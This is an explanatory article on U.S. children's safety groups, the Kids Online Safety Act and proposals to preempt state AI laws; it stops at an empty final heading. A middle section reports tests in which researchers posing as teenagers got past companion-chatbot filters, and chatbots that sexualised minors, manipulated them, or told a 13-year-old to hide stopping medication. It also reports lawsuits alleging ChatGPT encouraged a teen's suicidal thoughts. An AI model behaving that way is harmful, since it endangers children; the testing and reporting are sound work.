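# Children's online safety groups and the proposed exchange of state AI laws for the Kids Online Safety Act

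## The groups, the Kids Online Safety Act and what preemption means

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a bill in the United States Congress that would make social media companies and similar services legally responsible for protecting users under 17 from certain harms. Since 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop the states from regulating artificial intelligence. Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026) that the Trump administration was negotiating in June 2026 to combine KOSA and a block on state AI regulation in one deal. Should groups that have sought KOSA for years accept it in exchange for the loss of state AI laws?

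Much of the answer depends on legal wording. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, and a statute can do this narrowly or very broadly. So it matters what KOSA would give these groups and exactly which state laws a given clause would displace.

### Four groups

Fairplay is a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against technology companies' business practices that it considers exploitative. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), its executive director, Josh Golin, called the Senate bill the most protective of the children's online safety bills before Congress and asked both chambers to pass the strongest version they could within the year. Golin said the House and Senate already agree that "states should be able to continue to pass and enforce their own laws." Fairplay wants federal rules on AI as well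 as state ones, and it welcomed two federal bills on children's use of AI chatbots while warning that much work remained on them.

ParentsSOS, short for Parents for Safe Online Spaces, represents survivor parents, who lost a child to online harms and now campaign for new laws. Fairplay's *Parents who have lost children due to online harms launch new education* (2024) announced its creation, jointly with the David's Legacy Foundation. Maurine Molak, who co-founded both ParentsSOS and the foundation, lost her son David when he was 16. Members join to help pass KOSA, as ParentsSOS's *Survivor Parents Join the Fight to Protect Kids Online* shows in introducing seven new ones.

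By November 2025 the coalition had 20 families. In Fairplay's *Survivor Parents ‘Deeply Disappointed’ in House Version of the Kids Online Safety* (2025), Molak said that the parents had asked for one provision, the duty of care, in every meeting with legislators over three years. Molak objected in the same breath to overriding state laws that parents had "worked tirelessly to pass." These families have lobbied at both levels, so a trade would ask some of them to give up their own earlier work. ParentsSOS had already celebrated the 99-1 Senate vote that removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill in 2025. (Fairplay helped launch ParentsSOS and publishes its statements. The two are better counted as one campaign than as two independent endorsements.)

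ParentsTogether addresses parents in general, most of whom have suffered no such loss. Its lobbying arm, ParentsTogether Action, offers them guides such as *Social Media Sexual Exploitation Prevention & Response*, which covers how to talk with children about sexual risks online. Its *online safety* press releases include one from September 2024 about bereaved parents who went to Washington to press the House to pass KOSA, and one from April 2025 warning that Meta's AI chatbots in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook exposed children to grooming and sexual exploitation. The group was therefore working on chatbots as well as social media when Congress took up the AI moratorium. According to Fairplay's *After Landmark Hearing, Parents Look to Schumer to Move Kids Online Safety*, it had also joined Common Sense Media in backing a letter from parents that urged Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority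 leader, to bring KOSA to a vote.

Common Sense Media, best known to families for its ratings of films, games and apps, says it reaches more than 150 million users and 1.4 million educators a year. It too wants the Senate's version of KOSA. Its founder, James Steyer, complained in a statement that the House had brought back KOSA and a companion privacy bill in a much weaker form (Common Sense Media, 2025).

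Common Sense also negotiates with AI companies. It and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had each planned to put a measure on children and chatbots before California's voters. CalMatters (2026) found that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, whereas Common Sense's contained new bans on what AI systems children could use. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill, which Common Sense co-sponsored and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. On January 9, 2026, the two announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) says that it wrote the text. The measure would require companies to use technology that tells children from adults and to give California's attorney general the results of independent safety audits. It would also forbid advertising aimed at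 children and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in minors or simulating romance with them.

The announcement calls companion chatbots (AI systems designed or used to act as a friend, partner or confidant) unsafe for anyone under 18. But the provisions it lists restrict what these chatbots may do with minors without imposing an outright ban. Common Sense seems to have accepted this in exchange for OpenAI's support, though it presents the result as its own draft. Given this record, Common Sense may be more willing than the other groups to bargain in Washington. It also has more of its own work at risk there, because the measure would have amended the California constitution, and a valid federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes.

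### What the Senate bill would do

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, lead KOSA in the Senate. The Senate passed a nearly identical bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill on May 14, 2025, joined by the Senate leaders of both parties, John Thune and Schumer. By that November, 68 of the 100 senators had signed on. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote in August 2026, when the bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

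The bill centers on a duty of care, a legal obligation for platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) applies this duty to "design features," meaning anything that gets minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more on a platform. These include infinite scrolling, autoplay, push alerts, rewards for time spent, appearance-altering filters and personalized recommendations. A company must use reasonable care in creating such a feature if a reasonable person would agree that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it.

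The harms on the list are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use
- compulsive use itself
- physical violence or online harassment serious enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
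- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Suppose an app sends alerts to 14-year-olds through the night, and the company's figures show that many of them wake up to answer. The bill defines compulsive use partly by its effect on sleep. The company could foresee the harm and its alerts contribute to it, so it would have to do something reasonable, such as muting the alerts overnight. It would not have to guarantee that no teenager loses sleep because of the app.

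Other sections of the bill are more specific. Platforms would have to give minors the most protective settings by default, offer parents tools to limit their children's spending and time on the platform, and respond to reports of harm within 10 days, or 21 days for smaller platforms.

The bill gives states less enforcement power than its supporters' language might suggest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce all of these duties. Under the 2025 text, state attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and transparency reports, but not over the duty of care, and they could not use a breach of that duty as the basis for a suit under state law. The duty of care is the provision survivor parents value most, and its effect would depend on how actively the FTC enforces it. That gives those parents a reason to value state laws that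 a state can enforce by itself.

KOSA is also not fully an AI law. It covers online platforms, video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are likely to use, and it defines an online platform as a service that mainly provides a community forum for content from users. A chatbot inside a social network could well fall under the bill, but a standalone chatbot on its own website fits that definition poorly. It might count as a "messaging application," a term the bill doesn't define, but that argument is too uncertain for a parent worried about companion chatbots to rely on. Trading state AI laws for KOSA would therefore add protections for one set of products and remove them from a largely different set.

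The bill has broad support, including 75 cosponsors, but it has not passed. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026, with a version of KOSA that has no duty of care. Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its version by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), members of each chamber refuse to compromise on the duty of care. A president's help looks attractive when a bill has this much support but is still stalled.

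### Floors, ceilings and wider clauses

In a hypothetical case, a federal rule requires safeguard A, that a chatbot tell a child it is a machine. One state requires A and also safeguard B, that the chatbot give the number of a crisis line to a child who mentions suicide.

If the federal rule is a floor, states may go further, so B remains in force. Companies then follow A everywhere and also follow B in that state. If the rule is a ceiling, states may not exceed it, so B is preempted. The state may still keep its own copy of A, since it requires nothing beyond the federal rule.

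Suppose Congress instead displaces every state law on chatbots and children. The state loses both B and its own copy of A. The federal rule still gives children there A, but the state can no longer enforce it under its own law. Unless Congress gives state attorneys general a right to sue under the federal rule, they must rely on a federal agency to act. Subject-matter preemption, as used here, reaches only the topics that the federal bill covers, so a state law on AI in hiring would survive this one. A clause against state AI laws in general would displace the hiring law too, without replacing it.

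The Senate's KOSA sets a floor. Section 301 of the bill, as introduced in 2025, preempts state law "only to the extent that such State law, rule, or regulation conflicts" with the federal act, and the next sentence lets states give minors greater protection. Golin's remark about state laws, made the day the committee amended the bill in August 2026, suggests that the amended bill still sets a floor.

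Even with a floor, there could be lawsuits over which state laws give greater protection. Some would say a law letting parents read a teenager's private messages does, while others would say it gives less because it reduces the teenager's privacy. A court would have to decide. Such disputes matter less than the fact that section 301 limits only what KOSA itself displaces. If Congress passed KOSA together with a separate clause preempting state AI laws, KOSA's floor would not limit that clause.

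### Opponents of KOSA who also oppose preemption

Civil liberties groups have long opposed KOSA for reasons unrelated to the states. Their main fear is that companies facing a vague duty will remove lawful speech to be safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) also notes their argument that the duty of care might violate the First Amendment. Some worry about who would enforce the law. In his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. The groups also object on privacy grounds. *Kosa stories*, by Masnick, Mullin and Gellis, includes an article about the House package that Joe Mullin wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mullin argues that companies liable for what they "should have known"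 about a user's age will end up checking everyone's age.

Supporters answer that KOSA regulates products, not speech. Blumenthal compared it to requiring seat belts in cars, as Feiner reported in *Congress moves forward on kids online safety*. The bill's text partly supports this reply. It protects minors' deliberate searches, bars officials from enforcing the duty of care based on users' viewpoints, and states that platforms don't have to verify ages. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might verify ages anyway to be sure of complying with either chamber's bill. The seat belt comparison works well for autoplay and night-time alerts. It works less well for recommendation systems, which the bill also counts as design features, because changing what a system recommends changes what a teenager sees.

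KOSA's critics do not necessarily support preemption. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against KOSA, thought some of the House's changes improved the bill but still objected to its override of state laws. It opposes preemption of state AI rules for the same reason, and says it has found broad agreement with parents' groups on this.

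## AI companion chatbots and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

Children's groups repeatedly used companion chatbots as their example when they defended state AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing those laws for ten years. Steyer's reply, Common Sense Media's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025), mentions AI companions twice in three paragraphs. Common Sense had published its own tests of AI companions less than two weeks earlier.

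### Two tests of companion chatbots

Common Sense worked with the Brainstorm Lab at Stanford's medical school. Its testers posed as teenagers on apps including Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. They tried to draw out sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, verbal abuse, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

Character.AI mattered most because Common Sense Media found that it was the only companion platform tested that admitted teenagers. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the service refused many prompts from teen accounts. Testers still obtained sexual and violent replies, and for some testers the safeguards seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to speaking. In one voice conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual behavior even though the tester had made clear that the user was 14.

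A person who tries can get past the filters. Common Sense Media's public summary, *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), gives no failure rates, so it is unclear from the summary how often a teenager who isn't trying would see the same material. Robbie Torney, who directed AI programs at Common Sense, told Pluribus News that testers had found it "all too easy" to get around the safeguards. His statement answers the charge that they needed elaborate tricks, but it doesn't estimate frequency. Common Sense acknowledged that Character.AI might have benefits, such as helping a teenager think through peer pressure, but judged that these didn't outweigh the risks and recommended that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots.

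ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group for children's online safety, did count. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten chatbots for each child. They talked with each chatbot for 15 minutes and told it the child's age within the first five. Then they went back for longer conversations with the 26 chatbots that had offered ideas and questions of their own. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly 13 an hour:

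- 296 of grooming or sexual exploitation
- 173 of emotional manipulation
- 98 of violence or harm to the child or others
- 58 that posed mental health risks
- 44 of racism or hate speech

One chatbot, playing a Star Wars character, told a 13-year-old to stop taking her prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents.

The total of 669 is a poor guide to an ordinary child's hour on Character.AI. The researchers chose the chatbots by hand and then spent most time with the talkative ones. They also counted broadly, so excessive praise or a failure to challenge a stereotype could go into the same total as a simulated sex act. Sometimes they led the conversation, as when the adult playing a 14-year-old named Amir suggested that a homework chatbot pretend to be a school friend so that Amir's parents wouldn't worry. The chatbot agreed, though it refused to buy him alcohol.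 But a single reply like the advice about antidepressants, given to a user who has said she is 13, is enough to show that a safeguard failed.

Character.AI confirmed that users had created two of the celebrity chatbots in the test and that it had removed them, Mashable reported. This is only a partial defense, because the company's own language models generate what user-made characters say. In November 2025 the company stopped minors from having open-ended chats, according to a presentation by Robb of Common Sense. Both tests therefore examined an earlier version of the service.

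Even a low failure rate could affect many children. Common Sense told the Senate that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had been having sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company that October, alleging that it was complicit in his death. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reported that Character.AI denied this and asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds.

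In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued because of its ties to the start-up, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in Colorado, New York and Texas, Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. The filings contain no settlement terms or admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

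Matt and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025, and they sued OpenAI that August. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. Both of these claims could be true along with the Raines' allegations, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between.

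The Raines' case is still open. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last years. On December 1 the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

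Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines bring claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Garcia's suit made similar claims. These are old areas of state law that apply to car makers as much as to chatbot makers. They let a family seek damages after a death, but the groups also wanted rules that would apply beforehand.

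### State chatbot laws

Garcia testified for one such rule in California, a bill to require chatbot makers to adopt protocols for conversations about self-harm and report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Business groups wanted a clearer definition of a companion chatbot and objected to letting individuals sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thought the bill would violate the First Amendment. Governor Newsom signed a version of it, SB 243, in October 2025. Common Sense had backed this bill and one that Newsom vetoed that month, which would have prohibited emotionally manipulative chatbots for children.

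New York enacted its law in May 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human.

Other states have focused on disclosure. Maine enacted a law in June 2025 against using chatbots in ways that mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a person, and Utah has required certain businesses to disclose their use of generative AI since 2024. Some legislators wanted to go much further. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists a Minnesota proposal to bar minors from using companion platforms recreationally and a North Carolina bill under which chatbot platforms would owe their users a "duty of loyalty." A moratorium would have blocked all of these measures, enacted or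 proposed, unless an exemption applied.

### The House ban and the Senate's broadband condition

House Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill. The House text barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Haykel, 2025, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*). It exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt, laws with criminal penalties, and "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. The last exemption covered ordinary fraud statutes but not laws on companion chatbots, because those single out AI.

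Under the ban, the children's groups might also have lost state laws on social media. Its definition of an automated decision system included software that produces a recommendation, as a social media feed does. Haykel therefore thought courts might void New York's limits on addictive feeds for minors and Utah's restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll, though he doubted that the drafters had such laws in mind.

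Common Sense, Fairplay, Encode AI and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organizations in a letter to congressional leaders, announced on May 21 (Common Sense Media, 2025). The organizations named "hyper-sexualized AI companions" among the things that states could no longer address under the moratorium. Haley Hinkle, Fairplay's policy counsel, called it outrageous for Congress to impose no safeguards of its own while preventing states from imposing theirs. The House narrowly passed the budget bill the next day.

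Senate Republicans tried to deter state AI laws by withholding money rather than prohibiting the laws directly. Their first proposal would have denied states that regulate AI a share of a $42 billion broadband fund. By late June they had limited the penalty to a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, ruled that this narrower version could stay in the bill, News From The States reported.

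Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced on June 17 that the groups had gathered more than 60,000 signatures against the moratorium. ParentsTogether supported the campaign. Common Sense also publicized a poll it had run with Echelon Insights, in which more than four in five voters agreed that AI brings risks and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." That wording invites agreement, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the moratorium. In a less loaded finding, nearly three-quarters wanted both the states and the federal government to set rules.

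### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, was also a leading critic of the moratorium. On June 29, she announced a deal with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that states that wanted part of the $500 million would have to pause their AI regulation for five years instead of ten. The deal also exempted state laws on several subjects, including children's online safety.

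The exemption covered generally applicable laws, "such as" those on child online safety, and common law (law built up through judges' decisions), but only where they may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

The pause applies to the California bill that Garcia backed unless the bill is exempt, because a companion chatbot is an AI system and the bill regulates it by requiring a protocol for conversations about self-harm. California would argue that the bill is exempt as a child online safety law. A chatbot company could reply that the law isn't generally applicable, because it covers only chatbots, and that the burden is disproportionate, because chatbot makers bear all of it while a website that hosts discussions among teenagers bears none. California might show that the protocol costs little and that the burden is therefore not "undue," but the law would also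 have to avoid being disproportionate. A state law therefore fails this test more easily when it is aimed precisely at the dangers of chatbots.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *The AI Moratorium* about a Tennessee law that Blackburn particularly wanted to save, which protects musicians from AI imitations. They thought the condition most likely applied to the whole list of exemptions, partly because of where a comma was placed. They also expected that companies could sue to block a state from enforcing a law. The narrower reading, which applied the condition only to common law, would have helped state statutes but been bad for families like the Garcias and the Raines, because negligence and much of product liability are common law.

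The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, supported the deal and disagreed. The institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treats the new exemptions as a clarification of what general laws could already do, and predicts that states would stretch them to regulate AI under another name. Some states might have done so, but that prediction does not explain the purpose of the words about burden.

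In theory, a state could have kept its chatbot laws by turning down the money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that states could freely refuse, because the commerce secretary could make other broadband funds depend on accepting the money.

Common Sense rejected the compromise the day after its release. In a statement (Common Sense Media, 2025), Steyer said that the senators had written it without the group's input and that it was meant to roll back states' progress in protecting children from social media and AI. He added that Common Sense had worked with both senators for years on federal legislation and hoped to continue. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), the advocacy group Public Citizen called the child protection exemptions "meaningless" because of the burden clause.

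Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing it. Blackburn told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies continue to exploit children. Blackburn also said Congress would have to pass "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law before any future block on state laws. "Federally preemptive" is an odd description of the Senate's KOSA, which sets only a minimum standard that states can exceed. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had acted, but did not rule out a later block. This objection was much narrower than the groups' own, as Blackburn's later talks with the White House would show.

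Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably overstates how many senators opposed it. Common Sense Media (2025) noted in its statement that just hours earlier, the provision had looked as if it might survive. Without Blackburn's support, the moratorium's backers had little reason to keep fighting for it in a bill they badly wanted to pass.

### The argument about conflicting state rules

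The moratorium's supporters were right that differing state laws can be hard for small companies to follow. A company with six employees that sells a chatbot for practicing Spanish, for example, might find that one state requires a reminder every few hours that the chatbot isn't human, another requires an annual report on conversations about suicide, and a third bars minors. Before complying, the company would have to work out whether its tutor counts as a "companion" under each state's definition. OpenAI can hire lawyers for that, but the small company may stop selling in some states or never start.

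R Street adds that such a patchwork makes it harder for American developers to compete with China, and it cites more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up" across the country. That number seems to refer to bills, since a *Lawfare* article that made the same case a few weeks earlier had "1,000 AI Bills" in its title, and most state bills never become law. Haykel's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against the moratorium, but he accepts the economic argument, writing that preemption could spare start-ups high compliance costs and give businesses clearer rules.

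The groups answered that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. The 77 organizations objected to wiping out those laws "without putting new federal protections in place," and Steyer said that Congress had passed only one AI safety law. Someone could accept that conflicting rules are costly and still object to the moratorium as the remedy. If the problem is that fifty states define a companion chatbot differently, a single federal definition would fix it, whereas the moratorium would have left the country without any definition or rule.

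As supporters could point out, at least the House version of the moratorium would have left general law on fraud, negligence and defective products in place. But general law is slow and uncertain when the product is new. Garcia settled more than a year after suing, with no finding on who was responsible, and the Raines have waited since August 2025. Under a rule requiring a crisis protocol, a company knows what it must do before anyone is hurt. The groups therefore had the stronger argument in 2025, though Congress could weaken it by offering a serious federal rule.

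### Federal chatbot bills

By 2026, senators had proposed federal rules for chatbots. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18, require them to disclose that they aren't human, and create criminal penalties for companies that expose children to sexual content through chatbots. Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to build family accounts that let parents control a child's use. It would also limit manipulative features and ban targeted advertising to minors.

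The Raines, Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another parent who says a chatbot harmed her child, chose to back the GUARD Act. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported in April 2026 that they had sent the leaders of two Senate committees a letter that hundreds of others also signed. They criticized proposals that contain only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" or that leave most of the work to parents. They didn't name the Cruz-Schatz bill, but OpenAI had already endorsed that bill.

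Parents in general may be less set on a ban. In a survey of 1,511 parents of public school students, the National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) found that 79% wanted minors to need a parent's permission before using a chatbot and 84% wanted a legal right to limit the topics. Both ideas are closer to family accounts than to a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. The National Parents Union, which represents parent groups across the country, also asked Congress to preserve every state law that goes further than a federal floor.

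## The House version of KOSA and its override of state laws

House Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always passes. On November 25, during that effort, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released 19 bills on children's online safety. One was a new version of KOSA that had no duty of care and would have overridden state laws on the same subject. Children's groups now faced two federal threats to state law, and some suspected that House leaders were offering the child safety bills to quiet them about AI.

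### What the House text changed

Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, led the House bill. Smalley reported in *House Energy and Commerce Committee unveils new draft children's online safety bill* that it replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address harms to minors. Bilirakis's December revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), kept this approach. It lists four harms: threats of physical violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling; and financial harm from deceptive practices. It omits eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and severe online harassment, which are on the Senate's list.

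Compulsive use isn't on the House list either, but a separate section covers it. Under the Senate bill, a company whose app sends alerts to 14-year-olds through the night would have to take reasonable steps to address them. Under the House bill, the company would have to let minors limit features that lead to compulsive use, and it would have to turn on the most protective setting it offers. A company that offered only weak limits would have a good argument that turning them on was enough.

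These safeguards apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, and the House defined knowledge more narrowly than the Senate did. If an account lists its owner's age as 21 but is full of posts about eighth-grade homework, the company probably "knows" the user is a minor under the Senate bill, which includes knowledge implied by objective circumstances. The House bill would require proof that the company actually knew or willfully disregarded the signs.

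The House bill was stronger than the 2025 Senate text on state enforcement, though its critics rarely mentioned this. It let state attorneys general sue over any violation, including a failure to have reasonable policies, whereas the Senate text lets only the FTC enforce its duty of care.

But those attorneys general would have had little state law left to enforce on the subject. Section 10 of the House bill forbids states to "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act." The Senate's clause sets a floor and displaces only conflicting state laws. The House clause has no exception for stricter laws, and the word "prescribe" covers future laws as well as existing ones. The clause goes further than a ceiling, since a state could lose even a law that repeated the federal rule.

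Courts have usually read "relates to" broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an airline law with similar wording overrode state enforcement connected with fares, routes or services, though it said some connections would be too remote to count.

### Texas's SCOPE Act and Maryland's Kids Code

On the day of the release, Fairplay published a statement in which ParentsSOS warned that the bill could nullify dozens of state laws, including the Kids Codes in Maryland and Nebraska, Texas's SCOPE Act and New York's SAFE Act.

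The Texas SCOPE Act requires platforms to give parents tools to control a child's privacy and account settings, restrict purchases and limit time online. The House bill requires parental tools for the same purposes, so this part of the Texas law plainly "relates to" the bill's provisions, and Texas could no longer enforce it. Some parents would have less control as a result. The House bill lets parents change the settings of a child under 13, but parents of a teenager aged 13 to 16 can only view them. Texas also protects 17-year-olds, whom the House bill doesn't cover.

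Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was suing TikTok under this law for failing to give parents such tools, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A court would have to decide whether that suit could continue over past violations once section 10 took effect, 18 months after enactment. Texas could bring new suits under the federal act, but only to enforce that act's requirements.

Maryland's Kids Code requires companies to give children high-privacy settings by default and to assess the risks that their products pose to children. For social networks, the House bill would almost certainly override the rule on default settings, because it overlaps with the bill's own. The bill would probably override the assessment requirement too, because it has its own system of annual audits.

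Maryland's Kids Code covers products such as online games, which the House bill mostly doesn't. The bill's definition covers services that mainly share users' content and let people find and follow one another. Maryland could argue that a privacy rule for a game doesn't relate to a federal law on social networks. The game's maker could reply that section 10 displaces any law that relates to the act, and that the Kids Code is a single law, so all of it would be displaced. If a court agreed with the game's maker, children in Maryland would lose a state protection without gaining a federal one.

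A court would also have to decide whether parents could still sue. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the clause could wipe out state product liability law and "shut parents who have had lost children out of the courtroom" (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). His fear was reasonable, because Section 10 covers any "provision having the force and effect of law," and in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the same phrase in the airline law included common law claims. The bill's supporters could answer that ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and is too distant from KOSA to "relate to" it. But families suing Meta over the design of Instagram would have had to win that argument before a court considered the rest of their case.

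### The groups' response and the subcommittee vote

Maurine Molak, who lives in San Antonio, objected to the clause partly because she thought Texas was already getting results. She told The Washington Times that Paxton had won two of the largest settlements in the country, from Google and Meta. Those settlements were about data privacy in general, so they are weak evidence about child safety laws, but they support her wider point that a determined state can act without waiting for the FTC. At the December hearing, Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked who at the FTC would do the new work, since its chair was cutting staff and President Trump had tried to fire two of its commissioners (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*).

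Sharon Winkler, a founding member of ParentsSOS whose son Alex died at 17, said it was "bad enough" that Congress had passed no law to protect children online in over 25 years, and that it was now trying to stop the states from doing so. Congress had in fact passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, but little else. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on the House Version of the Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), Steyer called the House bills a "non-starter" and warned that they might erase protections in both Republican and Democratic states.

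The strongest criticism came from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse. Its executive director, Haley McNamara, said that passing the bill would be "worse than inaction" and that the House had removed all meaningful protections (NCOSE (2025)). The claim about protections is an exaggeration, because default safeguards, parental tools and audits remained. Whether the bill was worse than inaction depends on where a child lives. A 13-year-old in a state with no law of its own on the subject would have gained something from it, while one in Texas could easily have lost more than she gained. McNamara's claim becomes more convincing over time, because states could not have responded to new dangers within the act's subject.

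Preemption was the most disputed subject at the subcommittee's December 2 hearing, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Democrats' witness, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, agreed with Republicans that the Senate's duty of care was "overly broad" and could lead to censorship. But she opposed the override, saying that states were "light-years ahead" of Congress on AI chatbots. She and Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, both said that Congress could displace only conflicting state laws. The House had dropped the duty of care and added the override together, but concern that the duty endangers free speech is a reason only for the first change, and does not justify stopping Maryland from setting default privacy rules.

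On December 11 the subcommittee voted 13 to 10, along party lines, to send the bill to the full committee, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bilirakis said the latest text included feedback from parents. Two weeks earlier, Molak had complained that House members had barely spoken to the parents about the wording. The revised text still included section 10 and still lacked the duty of care.

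Joann Bogard, whose son Mason died at 15, attended for ParentsSOS. In ParentsSOS's *Survivor Parents Express Disappointment, Urge House Energy & Commerce to Advance Stronger* (2025), she thanked the committee for listening but set conditions: a duty of care that included compulsive use, no override of existing state laws, and freedom for states to pass new ones. Without major changes to the House version of KOSA, she said, the parents would have "no choice but to oppose it."

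### The argument for one national standard

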